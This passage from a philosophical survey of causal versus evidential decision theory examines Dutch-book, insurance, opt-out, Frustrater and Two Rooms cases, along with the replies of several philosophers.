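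Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who is sure that the opaque box is empty. When the two-boxer considers what would have happened if she had taken only that box, it seems reasonable for her to imagine knowingly taking an empty box, rather than believing it held a million dollars and being shocked to find nothing. Schwarz then supposes that she enjoys discovering that she was confidently wrong and values the experience at $2,000. If one-boxing would have convinced her that the box was full, she would have done better to one-box, since two-boxing brings her only $1,000, but that would be an odd reason for a causalist to take one box.

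If the agent in Psycho Insurance would likewise still think, after leaving the button alone, that the predictor had forecast pressing, she would decline the bet. She would then end up with $0, which is better than losing 50 cents. Pressing would not be ratifiable, so permissive CDT would not allow it. Schwarz doesn't claim that this is clearly what she would have done. He connects the question to a general problem in reasoning backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Such reasoning assumes that the agent will be rational later, but it also has to consider what she would do after an irrational earlier choice.

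The reasoning in this defence also counts against the good equilibrium. Suppose an agent has settled on not pressing and is confident that the predictor forecast this. If she pressed while still thinking that it had forecast not pressing, she would decline the bet and keep the $1 from the button. That is more than the 50 cents she expects, so she has a reason to press. Not pressing is therefore no longer ratifiable, and the best-equilibrium version can't recommend it.

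Only the evenly divided state remains. An agent in that state breaks even on average, but half the time she presses. She is then confident that the predictor foresaw it, so she takes the bet, and the two choices together guarantee a loss of 50 cents. Schwarz's two replies therefore don't work well together. If she would take the bet whatever she had done, the best-equilibrium version protects her and the permissive one does not. If she would decline it after departing from what she had settled on, neither version lets her settle on the act that makes money.

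### A loss when she could have had a gain

Spencer rejects CDT, but he defends it against this kind of argument. He uses a variant that he calls Ahmed's Insurance. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor forecast that she would take it alone, and a $50 debt if it forecast that she would take both. Before looking inside, she must also bet on whether the prediction was right. As in Newcomb Insurance, she risks $75 to win $25 if she bets that it was right, or $25 to win $75 if she bets that it was wrong.

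| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet on an error | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | −$15 | −$15 |
| Two boxes, bet on an error | $135 | −$65 |

Taking two boxes and betting on accuracy always loses $15, while taking one box and betting on an error always gains $25. The predictor is much more than 75% reliable, so both theories recommend betting on accuracy at the second stage. Let y be the agent's credence, before she takes anything, that the opaque box holds the debt. Then:

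U(two boxes) = −15

U(one box) = 75(1 − y) − 125y = 75 − 200y

Two-boxing is better if y is above 0.45. If she thinks the money and the debt are equally likely, one-boxing is worth −$25 to her, so she takes both boxes, bets on accuracy and loses $15.

Spencer says that an agent is diachronically exploited if she makes a sequence of choices that she knows will bring her a certain sum when another sequence open to her was sure to bring more. The causalist who takes both boxes fits this definition, but Spencer sees nothing irrational in what she does. He treats the problem as a game between her earlier self, who chooses the boxes, and her later self, who places the bet. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the earlier self thinks the debt is 50% likely. Each cell below gives the causal expected utility of a pair of choices, first for the earlier self and then for the later self, who has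 taken into account which boxes she chose.

| | Later self bets on accuracy | Later self bets on an error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes two boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self does $10 better by taking both boxes, no matter how the later self bets. The later self does $30 better by betting on accuracy, no matter which boxes the earlier self took. They end up losing $15, although both would prefer the $25 they could have gained if each had chosen differently. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Spencer thinks both selves choose rationally, and many causalists will agree. He takes the idea of the game from Ahmed, who concludes from such guaranteed losses that CDT is wrong.

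The comparison depends on the agent's initial credences, since with these payoffs the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if y is between 0.45 and 0.55. Above 0.55, the earlier self would rather take one box if she could rely on a bet on an error. An agent who has settled on taking both boxes is well outside that range, because she is 90% confident of the debt. This doesn't undermine Spencer's main point. He notes that whenever y is above 0.45, the pair of choices that loses $15 is the only one in which neither self would want to change her choice, given the other's.

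A causalist who accepts Schwarz's best-equilibrium version of causal decision theory does not need this defence. An agent who is sure she will take one box thinks the debt is only 10% likely, so she values one-boxing at $55 and two-boxing at −$15. Taking one box is therefore ratifiable. Taking both is also ratifiable, but she can expect more from taking one. Spencer's reply matters more to a causalist who accepts every equilibrium, or who thinks an agent may simply act on her initial credences.

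### What a sure loss would have to prove

A sure loss does not always show that someone is irrational. Suppose a woman about to go drinking thinks she has a 50% chance of passing a balance test at midnight, but knows that by then she will be 90% sure of passing. At midnight, a bookmaker will offer her a ticket for 85 cents that pays $1 if she passes, and she knows she will buy it. He now offers her 55 cents in return for a promise to pay him $1 if she passes. She should accept, since the promise will cost her 50 cents on average and she will buy the ticket either way. Together, the two deals lose her 30 cents whether or not she passes, even though her sober opinion is sensible.

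Philosophers discuss such cases in connection with the Reflection Principle, roughly the idea that a person's present beliefs should match the ones she expects to have later. According to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, a Dutch book argument supports the principle despite many compelling counterexamples, so such arguments can lead us astray. Rachael Briggs proposed a test for telling good Dutch book arguments from bad ones. The paper rejects her test as too demanding, partly because it gives the wrong result in some cases of self-doubt.

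A convincing Dutch book must therefore not depend on the agent's expecting to become confused. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the bookmaker also should not know more than the agent does or surprise her with an offer she could not have foreseen. Both insurance cases can meet these conditions. The bookmaker need not know the forecast, the agent knows what is coming, and she reasons correctly at both stages by the causalist's own account.

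The critic must also show that she made a mistake at some point, which is harder. In Psycho Insurance, no single choice would have protected her from a loss. If she leaves the button alone, she will go on to bet, and she loses $1.50 if the forecast was wrong. If she presses it and then declines the bet, she loses $1 if the forecast was right. She can be sure of losing nothing only if she leaves the button alone and then declines the bet, but she knows that she would take it. The evidentialist also risks a loss, since she takes a gamble that she is 99% sure of winning.

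To show that pressing was the mistake, the critic must therefore claim that this gamble is worth more than −50 cents. It is worth 48 cents by the agent's credences conditional on not pressing, but less than −50 cents by her unconditional credence if x is above one half. Critics turned to Dutch books to avoid this disagreement about expectations, but their argument still depends on how it is resolved.

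They could appeal instead to a requirement that a rational agent's choices fit together over time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* describes an opposing view, the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", which holds that there is no such fundamental requirement and that an agent is irrational only if something is wrong with her at a particular time. A causalist who agrees with Hedden can admit that the two choices lose money and still deny that either was irrational. Gallow recommends that causalists reply in a similar way, and he compares such losses to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone acts rationally and all end up worse off, except that here the parties are one person at different times who cannot bind herself.

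Gallow points out that evidentialists also have to decide whether rational agents should form the best plan and stick to it, so requiring this would not by itself favour EDT. The requirement could also cost a causalist more than it saved her. If she ranked the four plans in Psycho Insurance by U while x was below one half, and then stuck to the highest-ranked one, she would press and decline the bet. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she would lose 98 cents on average.

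Oesterheld and Conitzer think it odd to dismiss Dutch books here, because some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are Dutch book arguments. But a causalist can accept the arguments in which all the bets are offered together, since she could avoid the loss by refusing the whole set in one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also allow that some inconsistencies over time are harmless. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined her, a causalist would pay to commit to one-boxing, but afterwards she takes both boxes. They accept this inconsistency because in between she loses her causal influence over the opaque box's contents. They consider an inconsistency more serious if it leads to a Dutch book and no such change explains it.

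In the insurance cases, the only event between the two choices is the agent's first act. A causalist will say, as in Newcomb Insurance, that this is enough, because the act is no longer up to her. Spencer accepts that defence here. He bases his argument against CDT on a different case, Two Rooms, where he thinks no conflict between earlier and later selves can explain what the causalist does.

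## Paying to avoid one's own later choice

In the insurance cases, a causalist guarantees herself a loss by making two choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who does so with one choice, by paying a seller not to make her an offer that she could turn down.

The offer is the pair of $1 boxes from which the seller makes 25 cents a sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted to turn the buyer's average loss into a certain one without making the seller a perfect predictor, so they added a choice before the purchase. Adding it afterwards, by letting a buyer who regrets her purchase return the box for a small fee, wouldn't work on a sophisticated causalist. She would foresee returning the box and so wouldn't buy it.

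In their Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes his forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that if she gives him 20 cents, he won't offer her the boxes. He has not tried to forecast whether she would pay, and she cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. She knows all the rules from the start. Whatever he forecast, she loses nothing if she refuses both offers and 20 cents if she pays on Monday.

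A causalist pays. She knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance, and that she will lose 25 cents on average by doing so. She would therefore pay any smaller amount to avoid it. (The seller hopes that she will refuse, since he makes more on average by selling her a box.)

### Two valuations of the same purchase

The buyer learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. The seller did not predict whether she would accept the Monday offer, so refusing it gives her no evidence about what he put in the boxes. Yet on Monday she expects to lose money if she buys a box on Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes she expects the same purchase to make money.

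Solomon explains this by saying that a causalist ignores what an act would be evidence for only when she evaluates the acts she is choosing between now. She treats her future acts like any other uncertain events, and estimates their likely outcomes using credences conditional on those acts, as an outside observer would.

Suppose again that she thinks she is equally likely to buy either box and that the seller's errors are evenly split. The table shows what she expects to gain or lose under each forecast.

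| | Seller forecast box 1 | Seller forecast box 2 | Seller forecast neither | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 43.75% | 43.75% | 12.5% | |
| On Tuesday: buy box 1 | −$1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.69 |
| On Monday: refuse to opt out | −$0.57 | −$0.57 | $2.00 | −$0.25 |
| On Monday: opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The Tuesday figures are the same ones that led her to buy a box in the original offer. On Monday, she considers what she would gain or lose by not opting out, which depends on the box she later buys. If the seller forecast box 1, she has a six-in-seven chance of buying box 1 and losing $1, and a one-in-seven chance of buying box 2 and gaining $2, for an average loss of 57 cents.

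Her credences about the forecast are the same on both days. But on Monday she takes into account that her purchase will probably match the forecast, and on Tuesday she does not.

This weakens the causalist's complaint that critics of the original offer judge the purchase by the evidentialist's standard, because on Monday she judges it by that standard herself. She agrees with the evidentialist that the purchase will be a bad deal and pays 20 cents to prevent it.

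Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidentialist who knew she would be following CDT by Tuesday would pay too. It would therefore be wrong to blame the payment on the agent's use of CDT on Monday.

### The Frustrater

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, presents a similar case with a more attractive safe option. An agent can take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two opaque boxes holding $100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor called the Frustrater divided the $100 based on his prediction of her choice. If he expected her to take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

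| | Forecast box A | Forecast box B | Forecast envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

An evidentialist takes the envelope, because any box she took would probably be empty. CDT never recommends the envelope. The boxes hold $100 between them whatever the forecast was, so:

U(box A) + U(box B) = 100

At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to a causalist, while the envelope is worth only $40. Deliberating longer doesn't change this. As she becomes more inclined to take the envelope, she grows more confident that each box holds $50, which makes her favor the boxes again. Solomon notes that an ordinary causalist who keeps adjusting this way ends up certain that she won't take the envelope.

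Spencer and Wells also give a more realistic example. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take the ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she can't tell which is which today. She believes that commuters think alike, so whichever highway she picks will probably be the slow one. Taking the ferry seems sensible, but a causalist drives.

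Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing in their paper and are not evidentialists. They hold that an agent should maximize causal expected utility only if she can know both which option she will choose and that this option has the highest causal expected utility. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can know both, but someone facing the Frustrater can't, because once she is confident that she will take one box, the other looks better. Spencer and Wells assume that she can't randomize, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes randomizing.

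They also point out that CDT does recommend the envelope if the choice comes in two stages. Suppose she must first take the envelope or give it up, and chooses between the boxes only if she gives it up. At the first stage, she predicts she would pick an empty box, so she takes the $40. Joyce made a similar point about the two vials, where a causalist will pay for a coin toss in advance but not at the moment of choice. Spencer and Wells reply that the two-stage choice is a different decision problem, and that CDT still gives the wrong advice when all three options are available at once.

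### Two Rooms

Spencer adds an earlier choice to the Frustrater case. In Two Rooms, an agent who enters Room 1 receives $35. If she enters Room 2, she faces the Frustrater, who has already predicted what she would do there. An evidentialist enters Room 2 and takes an envelope containing $40. A causalist enters Room 1, although she knows that the envelope in Room 2 contains $5 more and that she would be free to take it.

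Her reason is that she knows she would take one of the boxes instead. If the Frustrater is nearly perfect, that box would almost certainly be empty, so entering Room 2 is worth about $0 to her.

The Frustrater doesn't have to be that good. Spencer gives an example in which she is 40% confident that all the money is in box A, 40% confident that it is all in box B, and 20% confident that each holds $50. If one box holds everything, she thinks there is a 20% chance that she would pick it. Then:

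U(Room 2) = 0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.2 × 50 = 26

She still prefers the $35. Yet if she found herself in Room 2 with the same opinions about the boxes, she would value each of them at 0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50. (If she is sure that one box holds all the money, the Frustrater needs to be right only a little more than 65% of the time for her to prefer Room 1.)

Spencer argues that this preference violates a principle of rational choice. In his terms, a decision "guarantees" a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would bring her that sum, and "forces" a sum if she knows that every option would. Under his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent who cares only about money, and values it in proportion to its amount, always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Room 2 guarantees $40, and Room 1 forces $35.

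He derives the principle from the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. She would rather enter a hypothetical third room containing only the envelope with $40 than receive $35. Room 2 contains the same envelope plus two boxes she can ignore, so it should be at least as attractive to her as the third room. She should therefore prefer Room 2 to $35.

The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. Spencer imagines someone with a brain lesion that makes him choose the worst available option. He would be wise to accept a smaller sum that leaves him no choice. But decision theory is supposed to describe perfectly rational agents, who don't need this protection. If CDT is the correct theory, a rational agent follows it and knows that she does. Such an agent prefers Room 1, which violates the principle, so Spencer concludes that CDT is false.

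Spencer thinks causalists should find the principle appealing because it resembles their own dominance reasoning. An evidentialist might reject it because of that resemblance, but a causalist can't object to it on those grounds.

She might still doubt that extra options are always harmless. Schwarz observed that in the coin version of Newcomb Insurance, controlling both choices at once made it likely that the predictor had left the agent with worse prizes. If extra options can be bad news in this way, preferring fewer might be reasonable. But that explanation does not work in Two Rooms. The envelope in Room 2 holds $40 whatever the Frustrater forecast, so no bad news about the boxes can make the envelope worth less than the $35 in Room 1.

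A more technical reply concerns the definition of U. Some causalists calculate U by asking what would happen if the agent performed the act and the situation otherwise stayed as close as possible to the actual one. If she is not going to enter Room 2, she might imagine that on entering she would be equally likely to take either box, whatever the boxes contain. Entering would then seem worth $50. But the more confident she is that she will enter, the more she expects an empty box. With a nearly perfect Frustrater, the two rooms are equally attractive when she is 30% confident that she will enter Room 2, because 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $0 = $35. Spencer answers that even indifference violates the principle, which requires her to strictly prefer Room 2.

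### Is this ordinary dynamic inconsistency?

Causalists already accept that an agent's preferences can change over time without any irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for this in Newcomb's problem, where a causalist would pay to commit to one-boxing only while she can still influence what goes into the opaque box. (They make the same allowance for evidentialists, whose preferences can change when they see what a box contains.)

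In the Opt-Out case, the seller makes his forecast before either choice, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to change what the buyer can influence or what she knows about the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the inconsistency comes only from her treating a present choice differently from past and future ones. The case differs from the insurance cases, where the agent's first act gave her strong evidence about the forecast before she bet.

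A causalist could answer that something does change on Tuesday, when the buyer becomes able to make the purchase. Schwarz gave this kind of answer for Newcomb Insurance, where the agent could predict her later bet but not yet place it, and the same is true of the Opt-Out case. But in Newcomb's problem the causalist changes her mind because she has lost control of something, whereas here she changes it because she has gained control. It is hard to see why she would pay on Monday to avoid having that control if she expected to use it well.

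Another possible defence is that her earlier and later selves have conflicting aims. Spencer took this view of his insurance case, which he treated as a prisoner's dilemma between the two selves, but he argues that it can't explain Two Rooms. If both selves think the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, each assigns a causal expected utility of $50 to entering Room 2 and taking a box, $40 to entering it and taking the envelope, and $35 to entering Room 1. Both therefore rank every option in Room 2 above Room 1, yet the earlier self still chooses Room 1.

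These figures leave out the earlier self's real reason for paying, which is that her later self will probably pick the empty box. The later self has the same evidence of this but disregards it. The two selves want the same thing and believe the same things about the boxes. Their only disagreement, which CDT causes, is over whether that evidence should count.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that philosophers need to do more work on what follows from problems with several choices, although they don't see how that work could justify paying on Monday. They add that anyone who refuses to judge a theory by such problems would still have to explain the original offer, in which the buyer makes only one choice.

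### Choosing a whole policy

The buyer would not pay on Monday if she could commit to a plan for both days. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT they call policy-CDT, under which she acts as if she had made such a commitment. She compares four policies: opt out, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is 20 cents better than opting out whatever the seller forecast, so she will not opt out.

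This saves her from a certain loss but not from a likely one. Refusing everything is better than opting out, but it doesn't have the highest causal expected utility of the four policies. If she compares them on Monday, after the seller has made his forecast, at least one of the policies of buying a box has a causal expected gain of 50 cents or more. She therefore refuses to opt out, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, compared with the 20 cents an ordinary causalist would have lost.

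*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines a formal version of CDT that has the same effect. When valuing a policy, it treats each present or future act in the policy as an outside intervention, which gives the agent no evidence about how things already stood. The paper proves that it therefore makes no difference whether she intervenes on her next act alone or on all her remaining acts together. An agent who followed this theory would value Tuesday's purchase the same way on Monday as on Tuesday, so she would be consistent and would buy the box.

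Policy-CDT also has to specify when the policy begins. Suppose it tells an agent to follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to just before her first decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that on Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem, with boxes filled on the basis of that scan. A commitment to one-boxing made on Thursday would have influenced the scan, so policy-CDT tells her to take one box. If nobody had offered her a peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and policy-CDT would have told her to take both boxes. Few causalists would accept that the offer of a peppermint can change how many boxes she should take.

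In another of their examples, the buyer's spouse makes the Monday decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT. The spouse will pay the 20 cents for the same reason the buyer would have. A couple who lose money this way seem to have made the same mistake as one person who does, but it is unclear whether policy-CDT can treat two people's choices as parts of one policy.

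Rothfus's plan-based CDT, which Solomon mentions as a possible solution for causalists, is a response to Two Rooms in particular. Rothfus shows that valuing present and future acts in the same way satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, but not in every case.

Even in Two Rooms, satisfying the principle may not benefit the agent. Spencer considers what would happen if she could choose a whole sequence of acts at once. Going into Room 2 and taking one of the boxes would have a causal expected utility of at least $50, so she would prefer Room 2, as the principle requires. Spencer rejects this way out because he thinks she can choose only what to do now. But if she could choose the sequence and carry it out, then with a nearly perfect Frustrater she would end up with an empty box, whereas an ordinary causalist would have $35. In Spencer's view, the agent's mistake is being someone who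 would take a box, and choosing Room 1 is a sensible precaution for such a person. If she chose whole sequences, she would still make that mistake but would no longer take the precaution.

### A causalist who takes the envelope

A better repair would give the causalist a reason to take the envelope once she is in Room 2. She could then enter the room expecting $40, and would not need to protect herself from her own later choice.

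Solomon thinks risk aversion can supply the reason. He uses Buchak's rule, again weighting possible improvements by the square of their probability. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the Frustrater forecast the envelope, and 25% confident of each box. Box A gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100. It is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25 to her, as is box B, so she prefers the envelope.

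Solomon concludes that the Frustrater poses no new problem for CDT. Causalists who think this kind of risk aversion is rational can take the envelope. Those who think it irrational can say that people are drawn to the envelope by the same mistake that makes them too cautious elsewhere. He admits that the second group cannot give this answer in Two Rooms, where the agent chooses a certain $35 although a certain $40 is available. Excessive caution cannot explain a preference for the $40, since both amounts are certain.

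The first group also has a difficulty when the agent takes account of her own decision. Suppose the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly divided. If she is sure she will take the envelope, she is 90% confident that each box holds $50, and each is worth about $45 to her even after the reduction for risk. She then prefers a box. Solomon finds that her deliberation settles when she is about 85% confident she will take the envelope and about 7% confident she will take each box. He counts this as a success, because she will probably take the envelope.

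But it isn't enough for Two Rooms. Before she enters either room, she expects about a 15% chance that she would take a box in Room 2, and that box would probably be empty, so her chance of leaving with at least $40 is about 87%. By her risk-averse rule, entering Room 2 is worth about 40 × 0.87², or roughly $30, so she prefers the $35 in Room 1. Solomon's answer to Two Rooms assumes that she can count on getting $40 in Room 2, but on the deliberative version of his theory she can't. Greater risk aversion would help against a Frustrater who is right 90% of the time, but no amount would help against one who is practically infallible, because an agent who was sure of taking the envelope would also be sure that each box held $50.

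The philosopher Rhys Borchert offers the causalist a different reason to take the envelope. Borchert argues that the agent's evidence is not specific enough to justify any precise credence about what the boxes contain. For example, suppose you draw a ball from a box of coloured balls and know only that three of the balls are blue and that one of those three has a red spot. You should be one-third confident that your ball has a red spot given that it is blue. But you have no basis for a precise credence that it has a red spot, because you know nothing about the other balls.

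Borchert thinks that the agent facing the Frustrater is in a similar position. From the Frustrater's record, she can infer how likely box A is to be empty given that she takes it, but not how likely it is to be empty overall. Without that unconditional probability, she can't calculate the causal expected utility of either box, so CDT does not forbid her to take the envelope. Borchert believes that the argument also applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's cases.

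On this view, CDT doesn't recommend the envelope either, and the causalist needs a further rule. One candidate is to judge each option by the least favorable credences that the evidence allows. The same rule kept the buyer from taking a box in the Adversarial Offer. A box could then be worth as little as $0, while the envelope is worth $40. Borchert acknowledges that the rule has its own drawbacks, since it can apparently lead an agent to turn down free information.

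One objection is that if the agent knows how reliable the Frustrater is and how likely she is to take each option, she can work out the missing credences by calculating how likely each box is to hold the money. Joyce thinks that she may do this. Borchert replies that she would be reasoning from "I will probably take box A" to "I should take box B", which is a poor way to decide. On Borchert's view, she should set aside her opinions about what she will do while she is deliberating.

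That reply is easier to accept when she makes only one choice. In Two Rooms, she has to predict her choice in Room 2 before deciding whether to enter, and she will enter only if she is confident that she would take the envelope. If she is confident of that, she should also think that the Frustrater has probably put $50 in each box. To take the envelope once inside, she has to ignore the prediction she relied on to enter. Borchert could say that the prediction concerned a future choice and that she is now making a present one. But then she is again using one standard for future acts and another for present ones, which was the original complaint.

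Other philosophers have built decision theories that recommend both two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer show how hard this is. One of their targets is Gallow's theory, which compares two options by how much worse each would be than the other if the agent planned to take it. If she plans to take a box, a perfect Frustrater leaves that box empty, making it worth $40 less than the envelope. If she plans to take the envelope, it is worth $10 less than either box. The theory therefore recommends the envelope. But if the Frustrater has $200 to divide, each box contains $100 when she plans to take the envelope, which is then worth $60 less than either box. Gallow's theory now recommends a box, even though the Frustrater would still leave that box empty.

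An agent who follows that theory can also come to fear her own later choice. Suppose that she can either take an envelope with $40 now or face the Frustrater with his $200 and an identical envelope. Borchert and Spencer show that if there is any chance she would take a box, facing him is bad news from the perspective of someone planning to do so, even though it should not be, since she could still take the $40. The problem can therefore arise not only for CDT but for any theory on which an agent expects to pass up a safe option for one that her choice shows to be worse.

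### Someone who expects to choose badly

Schwarz thinks a causalist need not pay in the Opt-Out case. In his view she should stay undecided on Tuesday, which is profitable if the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end. Paying 20 cents on Monday to avoid the offer would then be foolish.

If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz leans towards the view that the buyer should decline the boxes, and if she expects to decline, she has no reason to pay to opt out. But if rationality doesn't settle what she should do on Tuesday, she might still expect to buy a box, even though that would be foolish, and Schwarz thinks it would then be all right for her to pay to opt out.

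Schwarz and Spencer both think that paying makes sense for someone who will otherwise choose badly, and that a rational agent would not be in that position. They disagree about whether following CDT puts an agent in that position. Spencer assumes that an agent who follows CDT is certain to take a box in Room 2. On Schwarz's version, CDT does not tell her to take one, so following it gives her no such certainty.

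This defence works well if CDT has a further rule that requires her to decline the seller's boxes and take the Frustrater's envelope. It works less well if CDT gives no answer, because she must then predict what she will do without the theory's help. In the Opt-Out case, she will pay the 20 cents if she thinks she is more than 80% likely to buy a box. In Two Rooms, with a nearly perfect Frustrater, she will prefer the $35 if she thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that she would take a box.

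## Turning down a free $1,000 and paying $60 to swap boxes

In Two Rooms, a causalist passes up a guaranteed $40 because she expects to choose badly later. In Ahmed's Frustration and Delay, she gives up $1,000 to choose now, even though she is just as likely to choose badly now as later.

One of two closed boxes, A and B, holds $1 million, and the other is empty. A woman can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Five minutes ago, experimenters scanned her brain for one of two short-lived electrical signatures. People with the A-signature are very likely to end up with box A, and people with the B-signature are very likely to end up with box B. The experimenters then put the million in the box the scan indicated she would not end up with.

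*Frustration and Delay* sets up the case so that the $1,000 is free. People accept it equally often whichever signature they have, so accepting is no evidence of which one a person has. Someone with the A-signature has the same chance of ending up with box A whether or not she accepts. The million is already in place, and nobody can move it.

Ahmed has posted the paper as a manuscript on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal or drawn a published reply. An earlier version of *Frustration and Delay* sets the story on a game show in the distant future. About a third of the contestants turn the money down, to the producers' relief. Those contestants all follow CDT, and they almost always go home with nothing.

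### Why a causalist refuses the money

Let p be her credence that the million is in box A, and let c be the chance that she ends up with the box that the scan indicated. Then:

U(take box A now) = 1,000,000p

U(take box B now) = 1,000,000(1 − p)

U(accept the money and wait) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − c)

If she waits, she has $1,000 for certain, and she wins the million only if she ends up with the box the scan did not indicate. The chance of that is 1 − c, wherever the million is.

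The values a causalist assigns to the two boxes add up to $1,000,000, so at least one box is worth $500,000 or more to her. Waiting is worth less than $500,000 if the scan is more than 50.1% accurate (c > 0.501). In that case she refuses the $1,000, whatever she believes about where the million is.

If the scan is 99% accurate, waiting is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 to her. This is so far below $500,000 that she would refuse any payment below $490,000. An evidentialist has a 1% chance of finding the million in whichever box she takes, so she values each box at $10,000 and accepts the $1,000.

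The causalist only forgoes a gain here, but with the same valuations she could also be charged money. Suppose there were no bonus and she had to wait five minutes unless she paid to choose at once. She would pay any sum below $490,000, although she would still have only a 1% chance of getting the million.

The next table, adapted from one in the earlier version of the paper, separates her uncertainty about where the million is from her uncertainty about which box she would take if she waited. The credences in the first row assume that the scan is 99% accurate and that she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the million.

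| | Would take A, million in A | Would take A, million in B | Would take B, million in A | Would take B, million in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Take box A now | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take box B now | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Accept $1,000 and wait | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Waiting doesn't dominate taking either box now. In the third column, for example, taking box A now wins the million, while waiting brings only $1,000. But in every column, waiting leaves her exactly $1,000 better off than immediately taking the box she would later choose. A comparison of this kind helped the causalist justify refusing the coin in Damascus, but here it counts against her.

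Longer deliberation does not change her mind. At least one box always looks better to her than waiting, so she cannot be in equilibrium while she is at all inclined to wait. She also cannot settle on one box, because she would then expect the million to be in the other. Ahmed concludes that in any equilibrium she is certain to refuse the money and finds the two boxes equally good. He applies the argument to several formulations of CDT, including Lewis's and Joyce's.

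A causalist could use Schwarz's way of valuing indecision to deny that this is an equilibrium. If the scan predicts how her indecision will end, being divided between the boxes is worth $10,000 on this valuation, even though each box by itself looks worth $500,000. There is then no equilibrium, as in Damascus with the merchant's coin. Being resolved to wait is worth $11,000, so a backup rule that picked the best unstable state would have her accept the money, but she would still need a reason to adopt that rule.

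The risk aversion that helped a causalist to take the Frustrater's envelope does not help here, because waiting is not a safe option. If she weights a possible gain by the square of its probability, waiting is worth $1,100 to her, and each box is worth $250,000 when she thinks both are equally likely to hold the million. Judging each option by its lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions can lead her to accept the money, but only if her credences are extremely imprecise. If every distribution in her set gives each box at least a 2% chance of holding the million, each box is worth at least $20,000 by this rule, and she still refuses.

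### Can she take the money and then the better box?

Ahmed imagines someone objecting that he has misunderstood CDT. Suppose the agent thinks the million is more likely to be in box B. She learns nothing about her signature by accepting the $1,000, so in five minutes she will still think this, and CDT will still recommend box B. She can therefore take the money first and box B afterwards, and have $1,000 more than if she took box B now. If she thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the million, she will still think so in five minutes, and again the money only makes her richer. It seems, then, that CDT must recommend accepting it.

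Ahmed answers that taking the money and then box B is not one of the agent's present options, because she can't now bind herself to a particular box. If she takes the money, she leaves the choice of box to her later self, who is 99% likely to pick the empty one. Ahmed compares this to being paid $1,000 to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of winning the million. This answer relies on CDT treating present and future acts differently, which also explained the payment in the Opt-Out case.

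The objection has another weakness when her credences are uneven. If she is confident she will take box B in five minutes, she should be confident that she has the B-signature, and so that the million is in box A. She can't then also think box B is the better choice. Someone who thinks the million is probably in box B must expect to take box A, even though CDT would recommend box B if her credences stayed the same. Only an agent who thinks the two boxes equally likely to hold the million avoids this conflict.

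Her refusal is still hard to defend. A causalist can say that choosing now gives her control over which box she gets, which she would lose by waiting. But by her own estimate, she is 99% likely to use that control to take the empty box. She is giving up $1,000 to make this choice herself, even though she paid to avoid a choice she expected to make just as badly in the Opt-Out case.

Ahmed's argument also needs weaker assumptions than Spencer's argument from Two Rooms, which Ahmed calls powerful but quite different. Spencer assumed that the agent knows she will follow CDT at the second stage, and he needed his Guaranteed Principle to show that she had gone wrong. Ahmed assumes nothing about which theory she will follow later. His only normative premise is that it is irrational to give up $1,000 when the only effect of taking it would be to make her that much richer.

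### Why Joyce's reply does not help

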